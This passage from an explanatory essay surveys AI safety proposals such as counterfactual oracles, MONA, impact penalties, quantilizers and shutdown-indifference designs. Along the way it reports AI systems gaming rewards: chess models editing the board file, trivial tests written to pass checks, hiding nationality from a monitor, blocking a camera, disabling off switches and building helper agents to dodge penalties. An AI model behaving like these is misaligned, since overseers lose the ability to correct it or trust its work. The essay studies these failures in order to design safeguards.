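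| **Goal: fuel burned by real planes** | May choose a proposal for its effect on whoever reads it | Has a reason to influence regulators and airlines |

An AI asked to win at chess can also act outside the game. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research asked several language models to beat a strong chess program and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game, so their options went far beyond legal moves. Some of the models altered the file that stored the position instead of outplaying their opponent.

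The designers also have to make sure that the system has only the options they meant to give it, because an intended boundary may not be enforced. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 acted outside their intended environment.

### Tool AI

Most of what people want from a capable AI system concerns the real world, so a goal confined to a fluid simulator isn't enough. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky proposed keeping the goal about the world and restricting the AI's options. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The institute hoped to design a safe utility function for a very powerful AI. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked such a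 design, the chance of disaster from switching it on would be more than 90%.

Karnofsky's alternative was a "tool", modelled on Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user can follow or ignore. The user can also change the settings. In his account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

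Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, which are AI systems confined to answering questions. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle had a utility function and its designers had to contain it. A tool has no utility function that depends on how people react to what it displays, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick them. If it needs more data, it can print a suggestion that someone collect it.

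Letting a person review plans is appealing for the control rule because the person supplies the missing concepts. If the household system displays a plan that involves locking Maria in, she can reject it, using her own idea of control in place of the definition that nobody could write into `takes_control`.

Yudkowsky argued in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the difficulty is deciding what the tool should show its user. A map is enough to explain a route, but if the tool prints a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures cancer, people can't check that the protein will fold as predicted. A chess computer's full explanation for a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so something has to select what people see. If the tool selects the explanation that would give the user the most accurate beliefs, it has to find the user in its model of the world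 and represent what the user believes, so it needs at least one of the concepts it was supposed to do without.

Accurate beliefs aren't a safe target either. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example in which a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

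Even listing a plan's effects requires knowing what people care about. Suppose two plans would get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A useful summary would mention the music and leave out most of the other differences between the plans, because a complete list would be too long to read.

Karnofsky answered with a more exact proposal based on AIXI. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, and a fixed procedure with no utility function would print it in readable form. Another fixed procedure would answer questions about the policy's effects. People would study the results, adjust the program until the policies looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could write the two procedures, since AIXI's hypotheses are unreadable. He also said that giving an agent like AIXI a goal about anything beyond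 its percepts was an unsolved problem. He said this held even for an agent that had to make gliders (small patterns that move across the grid) in the Game of Life, a simple grid universe, if it wasn't told in advance how to represent the grid.

Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps also has limited inputs and calculations he couldn't read, but makes good predictions about real roads and displays them clearly. Programmers had solved this problem many times by testing and revising, and he trusted that more than a theory about a system nobody had run. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to be a guide. He preferred the example of the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. That entry blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways to see why it recommended a film.

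Language models have given each of them some support. The models can describe a plan in ordinary English, and they would probably mention the music collection even if no one had defined which effects matter. But training on people's ratings also optimizes the models' explanations to get favorable reactions from readers, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. A tool whose display step comes from such training doesn't fit Karnofsky's description.

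A person who approves each plan may also be approving something they don't understand. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* observed that people following a sufficiently clever set of directions could take over the world without knowing it. Another commenter there argues that mathematics with the wrong shape is equally wrong whether we label it "tool" or "agent", but doesn't deny that tools may be somewhat safer.

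### Answers that nobody reads

Reading a prediction can change what happens. If a route planner tells 10,000 drivers that a road is empty, the road will soon fill up. An oracle that is rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to choose predictions that will come true because people read them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a way to remove that incentive. They assume the worst, which is that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle and that the oracle is clever enough to find it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

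1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, and the system hides the answer from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until F is known and gives the oracle a reward that depends on how close the answer was.

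One suitable reward for the last step is −(F − o)². Since the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer, the oracle can affect only its expected reward after an erasure:

E[−(F − o)² | erasure] = −Var(F | erasure) − (E[F | erasure] − o)²

The first term on the right is the variance of F, which the answer can't change because nobody reads it. The second term is largest when o equals E[F | erasure], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. An answer that would persuade its readers to release the oracle gets no extra reward, because the reward is already fixed by the time they read it.

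Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people do see it, investors and customers react, and the profit is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody saw the prediction. If the oracle publicly predicts 6, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy would do best by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Publishing that prediction would raise the company's profit by 75%, which would make the prediction exactly right.

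The counterfactual oracle, a small neural network, learned only from the rounds with an erasure, and its error in those rounds fell to zero. It still made errors in the other rounds because it was predicting profits in a world where nobody had seen its answer. For the company above, it would predict 6 and the company would make 7.8.

This kind of error is desirable in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. If the oracle predicts that a bridge will collapse if nobody reads the prediction, engineers can read it and repair the bridge. The paper also proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so its operators never have to hide a real answer.

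The reward formula doesn't mention humans, but in the original design the operators have to ensure that nobody reads an erased answer. An engineer who sees the answer in a log file has read it. A trading program that buys shares because of the answer has effectively read it too, since the answer can then affect F. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Still, the operators can rely on their own understanding of reading and prevent it with locked rooms and disconnected cables. This is much easier than defining reading for a machine, as long as they think of every route by which an answer could get out.

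The oracle can answer only questions that the automated system can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. The answer is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, the operators could ask whether a plan would lead to Maria being controlled, but the automated system would need a test for control to score the answer, so they would still have to define `takes_control`.

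Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth oracle", which has to choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". People always read the answer, so reading it can still make it come true. If the operators instead allow any message below a certain length, they have to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, which requires judging how people can be manipulated. They also have to be careful about combining answers. If two oracles each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer, each has only 32 options, but together they can produce 1,024 messages, most of which nobody has checked.

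It isn't always obvious what counts as part of the message. If an oracle can choose when to answer, and an observer can distinguish 1,024 delays, a "yes" or "no" can carry up to 11 bits instead of one.

### Rewarding one step at a time

An oracle answers a question and stops, but a household system has to do a long series of things. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for such systems. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards it leads to later. In MONA, it gets credit only for

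r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually led to.

The first of their three experiments used a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each programming problem, the model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for example because they all had the same answer.

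To see how MONA prevents this, suppose, with made-up numbers, that thorough tests and trivial tests both earn an immediate reward of 1. The code then earns 0.4 on average if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.4 and 2, so it favors trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for the code doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests an approval of 0.5 and trivial ones 0.3, training compares 1.5 with 1.3 and favors thorough tests. Even if the overseer can't tell the difference and gives both 0.4, the totals are equal, so training doesn't favor trivial tests.

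Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned higher rewards than the MONA models but did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where the MONA models did much better.

In another experiment, a model reviewed simulated loan applications. The applicant's nationality affected the loan's outcome, and a monitor checked the model's notes for any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality in its notes and use it in the final decision. In the last experiment, an agent on a grid earned reward for pushing a block into place while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught the agent to obstruct the camera first and then collect the reward twice. MONA prevented both tricks. Farquhar and colleagues also report that MONA can work well even when the overseer's estimates are fairly inaccurate, but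 that the tricks can return if the estimates depend on what actually happened.

MONA seems to help with one of the hardest cases for any definition of control. A household system trained on how satisfied Maria is at the end of the year would have a reason to spend months making her easier to satisfy. Under MONA, the system is rewarded for the effect of today's conversation on her in December only if the overseer foresees that effect and approves of it, so nobody has to define what Maria wants or measure how it has changed.

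But an overseer has to approve each step, and a system can mislead an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards but still has one to influence the current approval, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. If Maria is the overseer, the agent can gain from manipulating her in a single reply, though not from a campaign lasting months. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery that earns a high rating immediately. And it only removes an incentive, so a model that acquired long-term aims in some other part of its training could still pursue them.

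A system trained with MONA will miss good strategies that people can't understand, as well as harmful ones. For example, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, AlphaGo made a move that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve of it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, because they think the harm those systems can do is still limited.

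### Scientist AI

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without having goals in it, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | theory, question) × P(theory | data)

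Suppose an AI agent proposes to take over all of Maria's bills. Under one theory, which has a probability of 95%, she will be fine. Under another, which has a probability of 5%, there is a 40% chance she will lose the ability to manage her own money. The Scientist AI calculates the risk as 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking any action whose probability of harm is above a set limit. With a limit of 1%, it would block the agent from taking over Maria's bills.

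They argue that such a system could be safe even if it were very capable. For any question, the data and the starting assumptions determine a single correct probability. A system trained well enough would give that probability, so it couldn't choose an answer for its effect on the reader. This position is stronger than Karnofsky's because it explains where the answers come from. However, an imperfectly trained system does have some freedom to choose its answers, and the argument alone doesn't show how it would use that freedom.

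The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. To enforce the control rule, its operators would have to ask whether an action takes control of someone. Bengio and colleagues want the system to distinguish a statement being true from someone having written it, which would help separate "no one is being controlled" from "a reviewer would say no one is being controlled". Someone still has to check that the system's variable for the first statement means what the operators think it means, which is again the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator.

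The system's lack of goals doesn't restrict the person using it. A few lines of code would turn it into an agent:

```
while True:
    action = ask("Which action makes GOAL most likely?")
    do(action)
```

Even if the predictor inside this loop is perfectly honest and has no goals, the loop as a whole pursues `GOAL` as well as the predictor can work out how to.

### The pressure to remove the person

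Karnofsky expected advanced AI to consist mostly of tools, because most software already worked that way. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders faster than a person could read them. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said that he usually starts by writing a program that answers a question. Once the answers are reliable, he lets the program act on them with as little human input as possible. He added that he had made many mistakes before learning to do this safely.

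The writer Gwern Branwen developed the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expects agents to outcompete tools commercially, because a tool has to wait for a person to approve its suggestions. He also expects agents to be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to spend their computing time. Suppose a chemical reaction works only above some temperature, and the cutoff lies between two of 1,024 possible settings. A system that chooses its own tests can halve the range each time and find the cutoff in ten tests. A system that learns from tests at random settings needs about 1,500 tests on average before it has tried the two settings on either side of the cutoff.

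But choosing tests doesn't require much power over people. The system in this example could choose only among 1,024 temperatures and still get the full benefit. Karnofsky would let a tool recommend what data to collect, and let it collect data by itself only after people had found its recommendations reliable. K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many specialized services, each with a limited task, could together do everything people want from a general AI, including research on better AI. Language models are also partial evidence against Gwern's second claim, since they acquired very broad knowledge from predicting text before they were any good at acting on their own.

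His commercial claim has proved more accurate. Companies soon gave those language models access to web browsers and programming tools and trained them to complete long tasks, because customers wanted finished work as well as advice. Keeping a person involved is expensive. If an agent takes 10,000 steps a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all takes 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A company would save most of that money by checking only the steps that could seriously affect someone, but it would need a way to recognize those steps.

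## Can effects and stakes be limited without naming humans?

A company that can't recognize which steps matter could instead limit how much any step can change. Seizing power over people is a large change by almost any measure, so a general limit on effects might prevent it without anyone having to write `takes_control`.

### Penalizing changes in ability

A robot that breaks a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and a robot that wrecks a factory's equipment interferes with everything the factory could have made. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty on this observation. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives an agent its main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. The agent pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

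R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current state, a is an action and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it did a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The denominator normalizes the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose Maria's household system has to fetch a parcel and has three auxiliary goals. With made-up Q-values and λ = 0.67, its options look like this:

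| Action | Main reward | Q-values | Sum of changes | R_AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 6, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk straight through a vase | 1 | 10, 1, 3 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Walk around the vase | 0.95 | 9.5, 5.5, 4 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Take over Maria's accounts and pay someone to fetch it | 1 | 30, 20, 10 | 40 | −0.34 |

The system walks around the vase. It leaves Maria's accounts alone because her money would make it much better at all three auxiliary goals, although nothing in the formula refers to Maria.

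Designers don't have to choose the auxiliary goals wisely. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, on the theory that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. If so, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue 30 random goals would probably also preserve its ability to do what its designers wanted, even if they had given it the wrong main reward.

AUP was tested in five small grid worlds, each with a tempting mistake: pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling the agent's own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would have destroyed it, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary agent made the first three mistakes, while an AUP agent that used a model to look several steps ahead made none of the five. In the crate world, as few as five random auxiliary goals were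 enough to prevent the mistake.

These worlds are very simple, and the "human" is an object that disappears on contact. The auxiliary goals assigned random rewards to states of the grid, and the programmers had already included the human in those states. A real system would have to learn a world model that represents people as more than moving pixels.

The weight λ also has to be chosen carefully. In most of these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing is therefore λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This method requires feedback on which outcomes were undesirable.

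### Choosing what to compare with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options more directly. Their penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where s is the state the agent is in, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there.

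If a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, it has four possible states. Breaking one vase makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 if we ignore travel time. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

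Counting states doesn't distinguish a vase from a person, though. If the model records only whether Maria is alive or dead, killing her also puts half of the states out of reach. A more detailed model would contain many more states in which she is alive, so the penalty would rise. The penalty therefore depends on how finely the model describes her, unless the designers give some states extra weight, in which case they have to specify which ones.

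Relative reachability penalizes only losses of options, whereas AUP penalizes gains too. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables its off switch ends up with more options than the baseline, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage it. Relative reachability failed a test of this, and so did a version of AUP that counted only decreases.

Both methods also depend on the baseline, the state with which the present is compared. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, an eaten dish counts as a loss, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. Using what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another, which researchers call offsetting. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt then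 puts it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

The usual remedy is the "stepwise inaction" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase and gains nothing by breaking it later. But this baseline misses delayed effects, so the agent has to compare what would happen if it did nothing for several steps after each option. In the off-switch world, the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. If it compared only the first step, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1 under an auxiliary goal of staying on, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it on the second step. Comparing with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250 at the discount rate Turner and colleagues used. Their version of AUP that didn't look ahead disabled the switch.

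They expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. On this evidence, the choice of baseline matters more than the choice between reachable states and auxiliary goals.

"Doing nothing" is easy to define in a grid world, but if a household system has managed Maria's medicine for ten years, doing nothing for a day may put her in hospital. The designers could define doing nothing as continuing her usual care, but they would have to know what she relies on. Even with a good baseline for measuring impact, Byrnes doubts that a limit on impact can distinguish advice from manipulation.

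### Building a helper

A capable agent might also escape the penalty by getting something else to do the work. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a forum post from 2020, Armstrong imagines a robot that earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain devices that would let the robot teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers add an auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. The robot starts two moves from the nearest teleporter. Under a heavy penalty, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying exactly two moves from a teleporter, so its ability to reach the red button never changes.

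Now suppose there are enough parts nearby to build a second robot. The first robot builds it without moving any closer to a teleporter, so it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The second robot walks into a teleporter and presses the blue button. If pressing the button counts no matter which robot does it, this plan is better when walking takes at least three turns longer than building.

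The second robot could also keep the first robot's measured ability constant, for example by taking it apart but promising to carry it to the red button in exactly two turns if it ever asks. The first robot never asks, but because it could, the formula gives the same value as before. Turner commented on the post that making such a measure track an agent's actual power was the main open challenge in the field.

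The loophole exists because Q measures what *this agent* could do, so the problem of copies and successors returns. The designers could add the helper's abilities to the total, but a helper needn't be an agent. The first robot might set a boulder rolling towards the blue button, and there is no clear answer to how well a boulder could pursue the red one. They could instead count everybody's abilities, but then the agent would have a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals. To avoid this, the formula would have to distinguish humans from the machines the agent builds.

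Turner later suggested making the agent's own main goal the only auxiliary goal and penalizing only increases in the agent's ability to achieve it. An agent wants power mainly to pursue its main goal, so building a helper that didn't improve its prospects would be pointless. Armstrong answered that the agent could program the helper to restrain the agent for exactly as long as pausing the building work would have delayed it, so that building and doing nothing would look equally good at every step. Critics also pointed out that this version no longer protects vases, since breaking one may not affect the main goal.

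### Sampling from what people would do

A designer can limit how unusual an AI's actions are instead of measuring their effects. Jessica Taylor developed this idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal, the quantilizer. It needs a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the trusted probability, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability.

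If D is the trusted distribution and Q is the quantilizer's, then no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding up gives

E_Q[cost] ≤ E_D[cost] / q

for any cost that is never negative. Suppose a person in the system's position would do something disastrous with a probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the best 1% of actions, so its probability of disaster is at most 100 times as high, or one in ten million.

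The inequality holds for every such cost, including costs that nobody has written down. For example, if the cost is 1 when an action takes control of someone and 0 when it doesn't, the bound applies even without a definition of control. The bound also limits the damage from a faulty detector. The detector described earlier missed ten dangerous plans in a million, and a system that maximizes the score would pick one of them. If all million plans are equally likely under D, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random from the best 10,000, so it picks a missed plan at most once in 1,000 tries.

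Quantilizing makes the system less useful. With q = 0.01, it does about as well as the best of 100 human attempts. AlphaGo estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play its famous move against Lee Sedol, so a quantilizer with this q, choosing among human moves, would play it at most 1% of the time.

The method's only information about people comes from the trusted distribution. Human behavior includes very few attempts to move the Earth or take over a country, so a quantilizer rarely makes one, but ordinary manipulation is common. If one sales message in 20 is manipulative, and all the manipulative ones are among the most effective tenth, then a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will send Maria a manipulative message half the time.

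The distribution is also hard to obtain. A very good model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves nothing to choose from. A weaker model would spread its probability over more actions, but partly because of its own errors. Language models are a natural candidate because they assign probabilities to the kind of text people write. Generating n answers and keeping the best, as in OpenAI's experiments with reward models, obeys the same kind of bound, because no answer becomes more than n times as likely. But matching a very small q this way takes an enormous number of samples. One participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, replied that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

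The guarantee weakens over a long series of choices. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted distribution is a coin toss. With q = ½, no single trade becomes more than twice as likely as under the coin toss. But suppose another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and runs the result as a program after a million trades. The trader could write any program of that length, one harmless trade at a time, although a coin would have only one chance in 2^1,000,000 of producing it. Applying q to the entire series restores the bound, but then the system can do only slightly better than a coin over two years of trading.

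*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed rewards, using recordings of people playing. In one task, the reward measured how far a simulated walker leaned forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers got better true scores than ordinary learning agents on all three tasks. But plain imitation of the recordings did somewhat better than quantilizing on two tasks, and only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation on the third.

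Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much good the reward omits. If some ordinary actions have enormous value that the reward omits, that value may offset equally enormous harms from other actions in the trusted distribution. A quantilizer can then make the harmful actions more likely and drop the valuable ones.

### Leaving the off switch alone

Another way to limit the stakes is to make sure that people can stop the system. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) sets out what this requires. As restated in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), a corrigible agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't prevent anyone from pressing it, doesn't try to get it pressed, builds only successors that respect the button too, and otherwise does its job normally.

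An ordinary utility function conflicts with these requirements. Suppose a system expects a utility of 100 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Its expected utility is 50. If disabling the button reduces utility by 1, doing so raises the expected utility to 99. If the designers instead assign shutdown a utility of 200, the system has a reason to press the button itself.

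Soares and colleagues studied a remedy called utility indifference, which Armstrong had proposed earlier. If nobody presses the button, the system gets its normal utility U_N. If somebody does, it gets a shutdown utility U_S plus a correction:

U_S + E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here, a is what the system did before the button could be pressed. In the example, the correction is 100 − 0, so the system expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. Disabling the button would lower this to 99, so the system doesn't disable it.

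With this correction, the expected utility of any action equals E[U_N | not pressed, a]. The system therefore plans as if nobody will ever press the button. A kitchen robot would carry hot oil across the room even if someone were about to switch it off. It would also let the button break if repairs took any effort, and would leave the button out of a successor if that saved effort. Soares and colleagues recognized that their agent had no reason to keep the button working.

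The formula can even reward the system for getting the button pressed. Suppose a project succeeds half the time, with a utility of 100 for success and 0 for failure. If nobody ever presses the button, the formula gives an expected utility of 50. If the system arranges for someone to press the button after every failure, the button goes unpressed only when the project succeeds, so the formula gives 100.

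*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a modified agent and proves that it is corrigible in a broad range of model universes. The proof requires the universe to satisfy a condition about preserving the agent's reward function. It also assumes that when several actions are equally good, the agent picks one that leaves this function unchanged.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that agents whose preferences meet a few ordinary-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent shutdown, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. He suggests dropping one of those conditions, completeness, which requires that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

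Thornley wants an agent to have ordinary preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but to lack a preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Many people lack a preference between two very different careers, but they aren't indifferent, because a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't make them prefer it. Similarly, the agent would never change its shutdown time for a small gain.

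Suppose a system produces 5, 9 or 12 units of work if it shuts down after one, two or three hours. Guarding its shutdown button takes effort, which reduces these amounts to 4, 8 and 11, but changes the chances of the three shutdown times from 80%, 10% and 10% to 5%, 5% and 90%. An ordinary maximizer guards the button because this raises the expected work from 6.1 to 10.5 units. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each shutdown time, and it leaves the button alone because guarding produces less work in all three cases.

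In 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to postpone their shutdown. Over a series of rounds, coins became worth less each time an agent repeated the same length of run. The best policy was therefore to vary the length at random while still collecting as many coins as possible in each round. The trained agents came close to doing this, whereas agents with an ordinary reward consistently chose whichever length offered more coins.

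The forum essay *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. For example, an agent might be offered a trade that costs 1 unit if it runs for one hour and gains 5 if it runs for two, followed by the reverse trade. An agent that refuses any possible loss turns down both. Committing to accept both would have gained it 4 units whether it ran for one hour or two. But an agent that makes such trades as a rule is weighing short runs against long ones, and may come to prefer one of them. Other researchers reply that an agent can avoid missing these gains by choosing between whole plans, without filling the gaps in its preferences.

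It is unknown whether training could produce such gaps in a very capable system, or whether they would last. The design also needs a definition of "this system" that settles whether a run has ended when a copy takes over from the original.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi keeps the agent's preferences complete and ranks its goals by importance. The agent gets separate scores for waiting for a human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The low-impact score is a version of AUP for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. These scores are added together with weights far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a serious failure at a more important goal.

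For example, suppose the five scores have weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. An agent that bypasses the switch and acts gets −10 for not waiting. Even with perfect scores for honesty, impact and the task, its total is at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. An agent that waits and tells the truth gets at least 10 + 6 − 1 = 15, even if the human then makes the worst possible decision about the task.

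Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, the best policy in a one-round game is always to wait, keep the switch working and say only true things. If the scores are slightly wrong, as learned scores would be, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the error. In the one-round version, this means the largest error in any possible situation. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time could still be badly wrong the other 0.1% of the time, and the theorem would then guarantee very little. Another theorem covers longer tasks and agents that create other agents.

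In the game, a human answers ON or OFF, and OFF works. The truth score assumes that every sentence the agent can say has a definite meaning, and so is either true or false. It doesn't penalize the agent for choosing true facts about Maria's bank to make her move her money.

Obeying the switch also doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi's separate proof about results assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the available evidence suggests that letting it act would be worse. Maria might see no reason to switch it off after months of conversations that changed what she wants.

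Nayebi says the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of collecting enough data and generalizing from it. That is an improvement if developers can label honesty, impact and a working switch more reliably than they can label control. But reviewers would still miss the hardest cases of control.

### Where the concepts come back

A proposal removes a concept if nobody has to apply that concept to build or run the system. Quantilizers come closest to removing "taking control of", because their bound on harm holds however harm is defined. AUP leaves "humans" out of its formula, but its auxiliary goals protect people only as far as the world model represents them.

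More often, a proposal relies on people to apply a concept without defining it. An engineer can put a button where Maria can reach it and a thief can't. Someone can compile a dataset of what people do without a theory of personhood, and an oracle's operators can keep an answer secret without defining "reading". However, a dataset covers only what people have done, and a button helps only if someone sees a reason to press it.

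| Proposal | "Humans" | "This system" | "Taking control of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Removed from the formula, but still needed in the world model and perhaps in the baseline | Comes back in whose abilities the penalty measures | Replaced by a change in ability, compared with a baseline |
| Relative reachability | Moved into the list of states and their weights | Comes back in whose reach the penalty measures | Replaced by a loss of reachable states, compared with a baseline |
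| Quantilizer | Moved into the dataset of trusted actions | Mostly removed, but comes back if an action creates another system | Removed from the bound, but the dataset determines how often it happens |
| Utility indifference | Moved to the button, as whoever is able to press it | Comes back in what the button has to stop, including successors | Left to the person at the button |
| Incomplete preferences | Moved to the button | Comes back in what counts as shutting down | Left to the person at the button |
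| Ranked utilities | Moved to the button and the training data | Comes back in the switch and in the agents the system creates | Partly moved into the truth and impact scores, with the rest left to the person at the button |
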